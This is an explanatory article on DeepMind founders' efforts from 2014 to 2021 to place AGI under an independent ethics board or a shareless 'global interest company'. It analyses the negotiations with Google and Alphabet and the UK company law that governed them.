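# DeepMind's proposed "global interest company" and its independent board for overseeing AGI

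## DeepMind inside Google and the first promise of an AGI ethics board

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in January 2014. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual tasks in general at least as well as a person. From the sale until 2021, the laboratory's three founders tried to put any AGI it built under a body that Google could not control alone. They first obtained a contract that promised an ethics board. They then negotiated over a nine-seat board inside Alphabet, the holding company that has owned Google since 2015, and later over a "global interest company", their name for a DeepMind with no shareholders and a binding charter. None of these arrangements took lasting effect.

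Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in November 2010. His co-founders were Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander he met at University College London. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. The investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

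Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014, for around $500 million according to USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate. Other reports of the price range from $400 to $500 million in Kopytoff's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) to an offer of $650 million in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies. DeepMind has depended on its parent's money ever since. In 2017 it lost £282 million, by Hodson's figures, and most of its income was £54 million that it billed to other Alphabet companies.

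### How a parent controls an ordinary subsidiary

An ordinary subsidiary is a company whose shares belong to another company, its parent. In UK law the directors manage the business, but the shareholders hold the ultimate votes. Under the Companies Act 2006, a simple majority of those votes can remove a director, and a three-quarters majority can change the articles of association, the rules for how the company appoints its directors and what they may decide. A parent with all the votes can therefore replace directors who refuse its instructions and rewrite articles that stand in its way, without anyone else's consent.

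DeepMind Technologies Limited, the laboratory's UK company, fits this description. Companies House, the UK registrar, publishes the name of anyone with significant control over a company. From April 2016 to November 2019 it listed Alphabet as the holder of 75% or more of DeepMind's voting rights, with the right to appoint or remove directors. DeepMind Holdings Limited, an English company, then replaced Alphabet on the register, with the same two powers. The register's highest band starts at 75%, which is also the majority a shareholder needs to change the articles.

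The founders therefore could not have protected an ethics board by writing it into DeepMind's own articles of association. UK law allows a company to entrench an article, so that the usual three-quarters vote is not enough to alter it. But the members can still remove an entrenched article if they all agree, and Hodson describes Google as DeepMind's sole shareholder. To limit Google, the founders needed either a contract that bound Google itself or a change in who held the votes, and in 2014 they chose a contract.

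### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The rising cost of hiring researchers changed his mind. When the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services in 2012, DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, while Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu pushed the price past $30 million. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis then felt he had no choice but to sell. Hodson, by contrast, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games.

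Either way, DeepMind had more than one potential buyer, which gave the founders some bargaining power. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a book on the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, reports that Elon Musk, an early investor, offered to buy the company with Tesla shares. The founders turned him down, partly because they did not trust him with control of AGI. Facebook offered more money than Google, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept their two conditions. The founders took Google's lower offer, which is fair evidence that they were serious about the conditions.

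One condition was that nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. (A former employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google has since signed a Pentagon deal with no restrictions against "killer robots".) The other was that an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee any AGI. Olson writes that Google accepted after months of hard negotiation. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, agreed even though he understood that a board with control over AGI would make it harder for Google to profit from the technology. The parties had not settled who would sit on the board, which Hassabis and Suleyman intended to assemble themselves.

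The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. According to the summary of the report reproduced by Afflictor, the board would have authority to decide how Google could use the AI research, a much wider power than later accounts describe. A board for AGI might have waited decades to make its first decision, but one with a say over all of DeepMind's research would have had work from the start.

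### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson reports that the contract behind the promise was an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two sides signed in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the laboratory might create it, to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. All three founders sat on the panel.

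Under the agreement, Google kept its shares in DeepMind, the right to choose directors and the power to set the budget. It gave up sole control only of AGI, which did not yet exist. Google still controlled DeepMind's other technology, including algorithms that helped to cool its data centres. In November 2018 DeepMind Health, the division that worked with British hospitals, moved into the new Google Health, and the hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that its hospital contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. Hodson's description of the agreement includes nothing that would have let the Ethics Board object to DeepMind Health's move.

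Several terms that would have determined the board's power remain unknown. The most important is who would have decided whether a system counted as AGI. Google could have used that authority to keep selling an ever more capable system as an ordinary product, without ever triggering the board's powers. If the board had decided instead, Google would have faced a real risk of losing control of its most valuable software. It is also unclear who could have appointed and dismissed board members after the first group.

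The contract may also have been hard to enforce. Hodson writes only that "both parties" signed. If those parties were only DeepMind and Google, then only DeepMind could have sued Google over a breach, and Google could have replaced DeepMind's directors with others willing to waive the contract. Founders who had signed in their own names, or an outside trustee, could have gone to court without Google's permission.

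The evidence for all this is thin. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but his account of the agreement and its legal force relies on one person familiar with the transaction, and his account of the founders' seats on the panel relies on another. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement and replied that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Olson also describes an ethics and safety agreement prepared by London lawyers, but her book came out five years after his article and may draw on it.

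No agreement, charter or term sheet (a summary of a deal's main points) has become public, either for this board or for the designs that came after it. Outsiders know those designs from Hodson's article, from Olson's book and her 2021 report for the Wall Street Journal, and from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis. The reporting is careful, but it depends on what participants remembered and chose to tell, and readers can't determine from a reporter's paraphrase of a contract what its clauses would have meant in court.

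### The meeting at SpaceX

Only one meeting of the board is known. Metz and colleagues say it took place on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. The accounts agree that Musk, Page, Hassabis and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, were there, but they disagree about some of the others. A longer text of the New York Times article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), adds Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, its chairman Eric Schmidt and the philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to human survival. Olson also lists Ord, along with Suleyman and Legg, but from Google she lists only Page, Sundar Pichai, who became the company's chief executive that year, and Kent Walker, its head of legal affairs. She adds Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's research after his doctorate.

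Google's executives were a minority on both lists, so they could have lost a vote, but nobody reports that the board had voting rules or voted on anything. The founders described their work and acknowledged that it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned of an explosion of disinformation, predicted that the public would blame Google for the loss of jobs, and argued that the company would have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away. The reported discussion covered the effects of AI on society but not how the board would control AGI.

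Accounts differ on why the board came to nothing. Sebastian Mallaby (2026), in *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist*, an excerpt from his book, blames personal tensions and clashing visions among the people at the meeting. Musk and Page had quarrelled that summer over whether AI would destroy humanity, and Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Musk came away with contempt for the whole council. Olson, by contrast, writes that the meeting went smoothly and that Google told the founders soon afterwards that it no longer wanted the board. Google said that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk was planning to support other AI projects, and that such a board was legally impossible. Some of the people chosen for the board found these reasons absurd and suspected that Google did not want to let go of a lucrative technology.

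The complaint about conflicts had some merit. By the end of that year Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a new laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind, and a company has good reason not to show its research plans to a competitor's funders. But Google could have resolved the conflict by replacing the two men. The claim of legal impossibility is harder to assess, because no account explains the obstacle, and Google had accepted the board in a contract that lawyers drafted.

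If Mallaby is right, a board of calmer members with fewer conflicts of interest might have survived. On Olson's account, the membership mattered less because Google could abandon the board whenever it became inconvenient, and only a change in Google's legal powers would have helped. Both accounts could be partly true, since a quarrelsome first meeting would have given Google an easy opportunity to withdraw.

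The sources disagree about the date of the meeting. Olson puts it about a year after the sale, when the founders did not yet know that Google was preparing to reorganise itself as Alphabet. Isaacson's order of events also places it before May 2015. Only the New York Times gives an exact day, and its description of the meeting draws on three people familiar with it, but that day falls after Google had publicly announced Alphabet. Whether the meeting came before the announcement matters for judging Google's conduct because, in Olson's account, Google had just dropped the board and promised more autonomy in the coming reorganisation as a substitute.

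### Public statements about the board

DeepMind continued to describe an ethics board as active. The Guardian, in an article preserved in the blog post *Deep Mind* (2018), repeatedly asked who sat on it and received one on-the-record answer. In January 2016, Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board whose purpose for the moment was to educate its members. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quoted him as expecting to disclose the names "shortly" and described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople.

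These remarks are hard to reconcile with the New York Times report that the board never met a second time, or with Olson's report that Google had already abandoned it. Hassabis may have meant a different, purely internal committee. DeepMind later had one, the Institutional Review Committee, under its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. That committee referred its disagreements to DeepMind's own executives, so it placed no limit on Google. When TIME asked Hassabis whether the independent board from the sale existed, he said he could not answer because it was "all confidential", according to the extracts in *Linkpost TIME article DeepMind's CEO helped take AI*. He added that the company's ethics structure had "evolved" since the sale. TIME also noted that neither DeepMind nor Alphabet had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop its parent from using its AI for surveillance or weapons.

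Olson writes that Hassabis and Suleyman, angry that Google had gone back on the agreement, complained privately to its leadership. Google offered them a clearer corporate structure instead of restoring the board. Under this structure, DeepMind would run more like a separate company and could keep some control over the AGI it built.

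## The plan for a nine-seat board inside Alphabet

In the second half of 2015, Alphabet replaced Google as the publicly traded company, and Google became its wholly owned subsidiary. Larry Page moved to run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai became chief executive of a smaller Google that kept search, YouTube, Android and the other internet products. Page had explained in an August 2015 letter, reprinted in Page and Pichai's *2015 Founders' Letter*, that businesses "pretty far afield" of the internet products would become separate companies under Alphabet. His examples were Life Sciences, which was working on a glucose-sensing contact lens, and Calico, which studied longevity.

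Page promised these companies a good deal of freedom. A strong chief executive would run each one, with Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin "in service to them as needed". But Page and Brin would still decide how much money each company got and what its chief executive earned. The main change for DeepMind would have been that Hassabis, as head of an Alphabet company, answered directly to Page and Brin. Inside Google he answered to Pichai, and he still did on 5 August 2026, when he and Pichai announced that Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive and become chairman, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026).

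### The offer and the term sheet

According to Mallaby, Don Harrison, Google's head of acquisitions, offered to make DeepMind a semi-independent Alphabet company with a nine-member board: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent (the 3-3-3 board). Olson adds that DeepMind would have reported its own profits and losses. She places the offer more than two years after the sale, which means 2016.

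The plan suited Google because it made the company simpler and removed a loss-making unit from its accounts. Alphabet was about to start reporting Google's results separately from the combined results of its other businesses. If DeepMind moved, its losses would appear only in that combined total. Alphabet's shareholders would still bear the losses, but Google's results would look better.

The founders wanted a formal say over how anyone deployed AGI. The 2014 agreement had promised them one, but the meeting at SpaceX had failed to deliver it. They also had to show that DeepMind could work as a business. Suleyman set up a division called Applied to use reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, on problems in health care, energy and robotics. Another team of about twenty, DeepMind for Google, improved YouTube's recommendations and Google's ad targeting. A source familiar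 with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half the money from such improvements. This gave DeepMind some income of its own but tied it more closely to the products the founders wanted to keep at a distance.

A term sheet followed in 2016. Olson describes one that Google's leaders signed, which promised to fund DeepMind for ten years, and writes that Hassabis told colleagues more than once how pleased he was that Pichai had signed it. But in her account, Google had by then withdrawn its first offer of Alphabet status, so she may mean a later document than the one for the 3-3-3 board. Either way, term sheets are not normally binding. Pichai's signature showed that Google was willing to negotiate on those terms, but the founders could not have sued if it changed its mind.

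### The candidates

According to Mallaby, the two sides had Pichai, Page and Eric Schmidt in mind for Alphabet's three seats. They considered Angela Kane, who had led the United Nations' work on disarmament, for an independent seat. They also sounded out Barack Obama and mentioned Al Gore, the former US vice-president. Nobody reports that DeepMind or Alphabet appointed any of them.

Olson instead places the nine-seat board in a later version of the plan, with Brin in place of Schmidt and three independent "commercial directors". She connects Obama with a separate board of six trustees, for which the founders also approached an unnamed former vice-president and a former head of the CIA. A single source told her that several of those invited had agreed. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's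 New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Olson relies more on former employees and unnamed sources. Mallaby and Olson may be describing different stages of the same negotiation.

The difference matters because the two kinds of independent member would have drawn on different experience when voting. Kane had spent years dealing with weapons that governments try to restrain by treaty, and might have treated AGI the same way. A commercial director would have been better at judging whether DeepMind could pay its bills, but would have had no obvious qualification for deciding when an AI system was too dangerous to release.

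### How nine votes would have worked

No account gives the voting rule for the 3-3-3 board, although Olson reports that the later nine-seat board would have decided by majority. The table below is therefore an illustration in which all nine members vote, the three people from each company vote together, and a simple majority of five carries a motion.

| DeepMind's three | Alphabet's three | Independents in favour | Total in favour | Result |
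|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Against | 1 | 4 | Fails |
| For | Against | 2 | 5 | Passes |
| Against | For | 1 | 4 | Fails |
| Against | For | 2 | 5 | Passes |
| For | For | 0 | 6 | Passes |
| Against | Against | 3 | 3 | Fails |

If Google wanted to use a powerful DeepMind system in its advertising business and the founders objected, Alphabet's three directors would need two of the independent directors to approve the plan, and the founders would need two to stop it. If DeepMind were an ordinary subsidiary, Google would not have to persuade anyone.

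If DeepMind and Alphabet both wanted to release a system that all three independents considered dangerous, the release would be approved by six votes to three. The independents would decide the outcome only when the two companies disagreed, so the board would have protected the public from Google acting against DeepMind's wishes, but not from a mistake that both companies supported. Competition with other laboratories to be first would give both a reason to support such a release.

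The founders might not have voted together either. Olson writes that Hassabis and Suleyman disagreed about how to keep AGI under control. Hassabis imagined pausing when AGI was near and calling in the world's best mathematicians, such as Terence Tao, to analyse the system. Suleyman thought this put too much faith in numbers and theory, and that people had to govern the technology. If one founder had sided with Alphabet, the company would have needed only one independent member to reach five votes.

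A higher threshold would have given the independents much more power. If a release needed seven of the nine votes, DeepMind and Alphabet together would be one short, so the three independents could block it. But Alphabet's three members could also block a release, even one that the founders and every independent thought beneficial. The wording of the motion would also have mattered, because if the board couldn't reach seven votes, a disputed system would be held back if the rule required a vote to approve each release, but released if it required a vote to stop one.

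### Replacing the directors

These calculations hold only while the same people keep their seats. If Alphabet still owned DeepMind's shares, it could respond to a lost vote by changing the board. Section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders of a UK company, such as DeepMind Technologies Limited, remove a director by ordinary resolution, which requires a simple majority. They can do this before the director's term ends and "notwithstanding anything in any agreement" between the company and the director. If Alphabet had set up the board in an American company, American law would have applied.

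Removing a director is slow but not difficult. LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a law firm's guide, explains that the shareholders must hold a meeting after 28 days' special notice of the resolution. The official note to the Companies Act 2006 says the meeting is meant to ensure that the director can be heard. The director can object, but a sole shareholder casts all the votes and can fill the seat at the same meeting. A dismissed director is still owed any compensation due, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Outline answers to problem questions* notes, but that is a small cost for a company of Alphabet's size.

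For example, suppose Alphabet's three directors and one independent lose a vote five to four. Alphabet could then give notice, remove one of the five, appoint someone more agreeable and win a second vote five to four about a month later. It might not need to do this, since an independent member who knew about section 168 would know that Alphabet could remove opponents and reverse the result. An independent's own motives could also be a weakness.

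There are two ways to weaken this power, and the first is to weight the votes. LegalVision says that no article or agreement can exclude the shareholders' right to remove a director, while Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* warns that articles can defeat section 168 by protecting a director who is also a shareholder. These statements are compatible because a company's articles can't forbid the resolution but can give some shares extra votes on it. The House of Lords upheld such an article in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), a dispute between a brother and sister over a family company.

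DeepMind could have used the same device. Suppose the company had 100 shares, of which Alphabet held 94 and the six directors from outside Alphabet held one each. The articles could give a director's share 100 votes on any resolution to remove that director. If Alphabet and the other five directors all voted to remove one of the six, that director would still win by 100 votes to 99. But Alphabet would have more than the three-quarters of the votes needed to change the articles, so it could delete the clause first. To prevent this, the extra votes would also have to count on any resolution to change or delete the clause.

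The other way is a binding contract. Section 168 overrides an agreement between the company and the director, but Alphabet could have promised separately, as a shareholder, not to vote to remove an independent director unless the other independents consented. A court could then award damages for a breach or order Alphabet to keep the promise. As with the 2014 agreement, someone outside Alphabet's control would have needed the right to enforce it.

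Olson suggests that DeepMind still had not solved this problem later in the negotiations. Suleyman wanted the new rules with Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor the other leaders could explain how that would work in practice. It was unclear, for instance, whether DeepMind could sue if Google used its AI for military purposes.

The published accounts also do not report who would have appointed or removed the three independent members, and the balance of the board depends on this. If Alphabet had chosen them, it would in effect have filled six of the nine seats. If both companies had to agree on each name, either could have refused every candidate and left the board split three against three. Independent members who chose their own successors would have been harder for either company to control, provided Alphabet had also given up its power to dismiss them.

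### Pichai's objection

Mallaby reports that Pichai objected to the plan on strategic grounds in November 2016. Alphabet's separate companies, which it called "bets", were meant for work unrelated to Google's core business, and AI was central to that business. The founders answered that DeepMind's mission was AGI, not consumer products.

Pichai's description of the bets matches Page's 2015 explanation that separating the companies would let Alphabet "run things independently that aren't very related". Pichai's emphasis on AI also predated the objection. In his part of the Page and Pichai letter, written some months earlier, he called machine learning and AI a key driver of Google's work and predicted a move "from mobile first to an AI first world". He used DeepMind as an example. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that March, and Pichai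 presented the victory as a step towards AI that could help people with everyday tasks.

DeepMind's staffing supported the founders' argument. About twenty people worked on Google's products, while hundreds of researchers, according to Olson, were free to pursue AGI. But Pichai's argument was about what the technology could do for Google, and the founders' own goal strengthened it. AGI would improve search, advertising, translation and almost everything else that Google sold, so as DeepMind came closer to AGI, it would become more useful to Google and less like a company that made contact lenses.

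His objection was about business strategy, not law. Alphabet could have given an independent board power over a core business, but it had little reason to. The founders thought AGI needed outside control because it would be so powerful, but that power also made it valuable to Google. With such a board, whenever DeepMind objected, Google would have needed the votes of at least two outsiders to use technology it expected its products to depend on.

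Olson gives much the same explanation for Google's retreat. Google's executives told DeepMind's founders they were dropping the plan to make it an Alphabet company, because AI and DeepMind had become more important to Google than ever. They promised to look for a compromise, and eventually suggested that DeepMind could partly separate from the group. Alphabet would keep only part of the ownership, and a board of trustees would oversee the development of superintelligence.

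## The global interest company, a DeepMind without shareholders

If Alphabet kept only part of DeepMind, someone else would have to hold the remaining votes. The founders proposed a "global interest company", based on an existing legal form called the company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. Olson writes that Hassabis and Suleyman hired investment bankers to plan the separation and asked two London law firms to draft the legal plans. They also consulted a leading British expert on commercial disputes, who had worked on deals for Shell and Vodafone.

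### How a company limited by guarantee works

Under section 3 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the members of a guarantee company promise to contribute a fixed amount, often £1, if it closes with debts. Section 5 prevents the company from having share capital. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains that nobody can own a guarantee company the way shareholders own a share company. Its members still control it as shareholders would. They can dismiss directors and change the articles, but they have no stake to sell.

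Each member has one vote, regardless of how much money it has contributed, unless the articles provide otherwise. Suppose DeepMind had seven members, one of them Google. Google would have to persuade three of the others to remove a director. It would have to persuade five to change the articles, and it could not block such a change on its own.

Entrenchment would also have worked better in such a company, because Google would no longer have been the only member. If an article required unanimity to change, any one of the seven members could have blocked a change unless a court ordered it.

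The form also allows directors to have a different duty. Section 172(1) of the Act requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members. DeepMind's directors work under this rule today, and DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* reports that they intended to "promote the long-term success of the Company". But if a company has purposes beyond its members' benefit, section 172(2) requires the directors to pursue those purposes instead. If DeepMind's articles had restricted its objects to developing AGI for humanity, a director could have rejected a profitable use of AGI without breaching that duty.

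Enforcing the duty would have been harder. Directors owe it to the company, so only the company, or a member acting on its behalf, can sue them for breaching it. Section 172 also lets directors judge in good faith what serves the company's purposes, and courts rarely overrule them. If the directors had wrongly signed a contract that gave Google control of AGI, the contract would probably have stood, because section 40 protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. A member could have asked a court to block the contract, but only before the directors had committed the company to it.

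Who the members were therefore mattered more than anything else in the design. Neither Mallaby, in *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist*, nor Olson says who they would have been. In many guarantee companies, the directors approve new members. Under that rule, DeepMind's directors would have chosen the only people who could dismiss them. This would have kept Google out but left the directors answerable to nobody else.

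The founders' plan went further than the law requires. It bound the company to a charter and ruled out dividends, although the Act allows a guarantee company to distribute profits to its members. The Act includes a similar ban on dividends in section 62, *Continuation of existing exemption*, which allows some older guarantee companies to leave "limited" out of their names. Their articles must devote their income to objects such as science, prohibit dividends and pass any assets left at closure to a similar body. That last rule would have protected DeepMind by stopping the members from closing the company and taking its technology, but nobody reports whether the plan included one.

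The founders could also have used a similarly named legal category, the community interest company, which is intended for social enterprises (Section 6, *Community interest companies*). These companies may have shares or be limited by guarantee. A public regulator supervises them and can remove their directors in serious cases, and the law restricts transfers of their assets for less than full value. A "global interest company" would have had no such regulator unless it had also registered as a community interest company or a charity.

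### Leaving Google without its consent

The Act has no procedure for turning a share company such as DeepMind Technologies Limited directly into a guarantee company. The founders would have needed to form a new company and either have Google transfer DeepMind's business to it or start again.

According to Mallaby, they explored starting again in 2016 and 2017. They aimed to raise $5 billion, and Reid Hoffman, who had attended the 2015 board meeting at SpaceX, committed $1 billion. A guarantee company can't sell shares, so Hoffman could not have bought a stake. His money would have had to be a gift, a loan or a payment for something else. The terms are not public.

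The plan faced three legal obstacles. DeepMind's researchers were Google employees, so each would have had to resign to join the new company. Their contracts contained non-compete clauses, which English courts enforce only as far as they reasonably protect the employer's business. Google also owned the intellectual property, so researchers who left could take their skills and general knowledge but not AlphaGo's code or unpublished work. According to its accounts for 2024, DeepMind still depends on other group companies for the "talent" that carries out its research.

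This version would have given the founders the most independence, since Google would have had neither a vote nor control of the funding. But it would not have limited what Google did with AI, because the new charter would have bound only DeepMind, which would have become a competitor. Google would have kept DeepMind's existing technology and its own laboratory, Google Brain, and could have gone on to build AGI without an independent board.

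The two accounts of Hoffman's position are hard to reconcile. Olson writes that Hoffman looked at the lawyers' outlines of the new company and tried to persuade the founders to stay. He warned them that their interests differed from Google's and that they shouldn't spend so much time on a separation without being sure Google would agree, which in the end it didn't. He also thought a guarantee company was complicated, unrealistic and untried for this purpose, and that a commercial company could serve altruistic ends. Hoffman may have offered the money first and changed his mind later, or he may have supported a clean break while doubting Google would ever consent to one.

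### The version negotiated with Google

In 2017, probably in June, the founders presented a different plan to more than 300 employees at a retreat in Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands. Olson dates the retreat to May, but also places it a few weeks after AlphaGo's match in China, which took place that month. Mallaby describes a slide showing two boxes connected by a technology licence. According to Olson, the founders compared the new DeepMind to the United Nations and the Gates Foundation, and attendees told her that the staff were delighted. They would keep their technology-company salaries while working on the world's largest problems.

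The founders asked staff who knew of the plan to keep it secret, even from colleagues. Some used the code name "watermelon" or discussed it only on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and some managers advised staff to stay off Gmail. Executives then repeatedly told staff that the separation from Google was six months away.

Olson writes that DeepMind would become a nonprofit in which Google held some of the shares, but a guarantee company can't have shares. Google could have been one of its members, or owned shares in a separate company beneath it. In her account, the founders first imagined an entirely new legal form and chose the guarantee company later. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Olson's Wall Street Journal report, also lists a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style structure as separate options. The founders probably used one name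 for several designs, only some of which gave Alphabet a stake.

Mallaby reports that in early 2018 the two sides had a term sheet under which the research company would receive $15 billion over ten years and DeepMind's applied work would move into Google. This is probably the non-binding ten-year funding document that Olson says Pichai signed.

### Google as funder and customer

The term sheet offered an average of $1.5 billion a year. According to its accounts, DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 on income of about £103 million, and about £477 million in 2019 on income of about £266 million, so its total costs were roughly £573 million and £743 million. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* converts the 2019 loss to around $660 million. At that exchange rate, its 2019 costs were a little over $1 billion.

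The offer was therefore generous by the standards of the time. But those costs had risen by about 30% in a year. If they started at $1 billion a year, $15 billion would last the decade with annual growth of 8% or 9%, but would run out in the seventh year with growth of 30%. Moving the applied work to Google would have reduced the costs, and licence fees might have brought in more money. Neither account reports whether the $15 billion included the use of Google's computers, which would have made a large difference.

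A guarantee company would also have had fewer ways to cover a shortfall. In October 2019, DeepMind issued 5.25 billion new shares for £525 million, according to CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a page of company data. Without shares to issue, DeepMind would have had to borrow, find donors or ask Google for more money.

The licence would have increased DeepMind's dependence on Google's funding. Olson writes that Alphabet would have had an exclusive licence to use DeepMind's innovations to improve Google's search services, while DeepMind would have spent most of its money and effort on drug discovery, health care and climate change. An exclusive licence normally prevents the owner from licensing the same use to anyone else, so DeepMind could not have sold its search technology to Microsoft if Google had cut its funding.

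Much would have depended on how the licence defined that use. If it covered every technology that could improve a search engine, Google could have claimed AGI as soon as DeepMind built it. A licence that listed particular systems, or required the trustees' approval for each new one, would have let DeepMind refuse. The founders would also have needed a right to end the licence if Google misused the technology. The published accounts don't include these clauses.

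Google could no longer have dismissed DeepMind's directors, but it could still have influenced them through funding. If the trustees had refused to release a system in the eighth year, Google might have had to keep paying until the tenth, unless the final contract had an exit clause. But the directors would have known that they would soon have to ask for new funding. The founders could have reduced this pressure by getting the money in advance or finding other funders. Google would also have depended on DeepMind, but less heavily because it had Google Brain.

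### The charter and the trustees

The charter's terms are unpublished, so what it would have prohibited is unknown. Olson reports that DeepMind asked staff to draft guidelines against using its AI for human rights abuses or, more generally, for bad purposes, but nobody could say exactly what counted as a bad purpose. The founders also failed to agree on clear limits for its use in weapons, even though a ban on military use had been one of their conditions in 2014. At one point, fewer than twelve of DeepMind's almost one thousand staff worked on ethics.

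The charter's legal force would have depended on where the founders put it. In the company's articles, it would have bound the directors and members could have enforced it, whereas the directors could have changed a policy document whenever they liked. Neither document would have bound Google outside the company, so any limit on what Google did with licensed technology would also have had to be in the licence.

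According to Olson's book, the six trustees would have kept the company to its social and ethical mission, while the nine-seat operating board managed it from day to day. The company would have published the trustees' names and decisions. If the trustees had publicly disagreed with Google, Google would have had to explain itself to its employees, which would have put modest pressure on it. Olson doesn't report whether the trustees could overrule the operating board. If they were also the company's legal members, they could have dismissed its directors. Otherwise, they would have needed specific powers in the company's articles, such as a veto over the release of AGI.

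Two of the founders came to doubt this part of the plan. Hassabis seemed unsure that independent ethics boards were practical. According to a person familiar with his thinking, Suleyman eventually decided that six trustees were too few to have so much influence. He felt safer with Google in control because thousands of shareholders and employees could affect its decisions, and he pointed to the staff protests that had led Google to abandon a Pentagon contract. But Suleyman was by then a Google executive, and employees who protest have no legal right to block the company's decisions.

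The table compares the two versions with an ordinary subsidiary and the earlier nine-seat board. The entries on owners, profits and duty in the last two columns assume a company limited by guarantee.

| | Ordinary subsidiary | 3-3-3 Alphabet company | Company outside Google, 2016–17 | Company negotiated with Google, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Parent | Alphabet | None; members not reported | None; members not reported. Olson also describes a part-stake for Alphabet |
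| Who appoints directors | Parent | Not reported; three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independents | Not reported | Not reported |
| Profits | Available to the parent as dividends | Separate accounts; dividend terms not reported | No dividends | No dividends |
| Directors' duty | Company's success for its shareholders' benefit | Not reported | Purposes in the charter, if the articles included them | Purposes in the charter, if the articles included them |
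| Intellectual property | Under the parent's control | Not reported | Google keeps existing work | Licence to Google; ownership not reported |
| Funding | Parent | Amount not reported | $5 billion target, including $1 billion from Hoffman | $15 billion from Google over ten years |

### The end of the talks

The founders lost their main supporter in December 2019, when Larry Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet. Pichai, who already ran Google and had objected to the separation in 2016, replaced him. Former employees told Olson that when Pichai had pressed DeepMind to do more work for Google, Hassabis had gone to Page and got what he wanted.

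In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. According to The Verge Today, Google said a nonprofit's legal structure made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. This was a reasonable commercial objection, but Google had known about the cost in 2018, when the term sheet would have committed it to $15 billion more. One former senior manager told Olson that Google had strung the founders along for five years while DeepMind grew bigger and more dependent on it. The delay did make DeepMind bigger and more dependent, but Google may have become less willing to part with it as AI became more valuable to its business. The published evidence can't settle which explanation is right.

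DeepMind publicly described the talks as exploring "different structures within the Alphabet group" and said it still had "operational autonomy". That wording doesn't fit a guarantee company, which Alphabet would not have owned. Hassabis presented the outcome to his staff as good news because DeepMind would keep its funding. Staff would also get DeepMind email addresses to replace their Google ones. DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary, and its founders did not gain control of its legal board. In April 2024, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* listed two serving directors: an American lawyer with an address at Google's headquarters, appointed in January 2014, and an Irish business executive based in Dublin.

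Hassabis also announced that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, any team can ask for advice. Reviewers compare the proposal with Google's principles and past decisions, then decide whether Google should pursue it. If a decision could affect several products, a council of senior Google executives makes it instead, and the result can become a precedent. Google doesn't name this council, but it is probably the Advanced Technology Review Council.

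Accounts of the board's membership differ. Olson writes in her book that the members were all Google executives, with nobody from DeepMind. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), a summary of the Journal's report, describes a board of mainly senior Google executives. It adds that Suleyman, who had moved to Google, already had a seat and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. The 2021 account is more convincing because it attributes those details to Google and DeepMind. But Suleyman and Ibrahim both worked for Alphabet companies, so their seats gave nobody outside Alphabet a vote.

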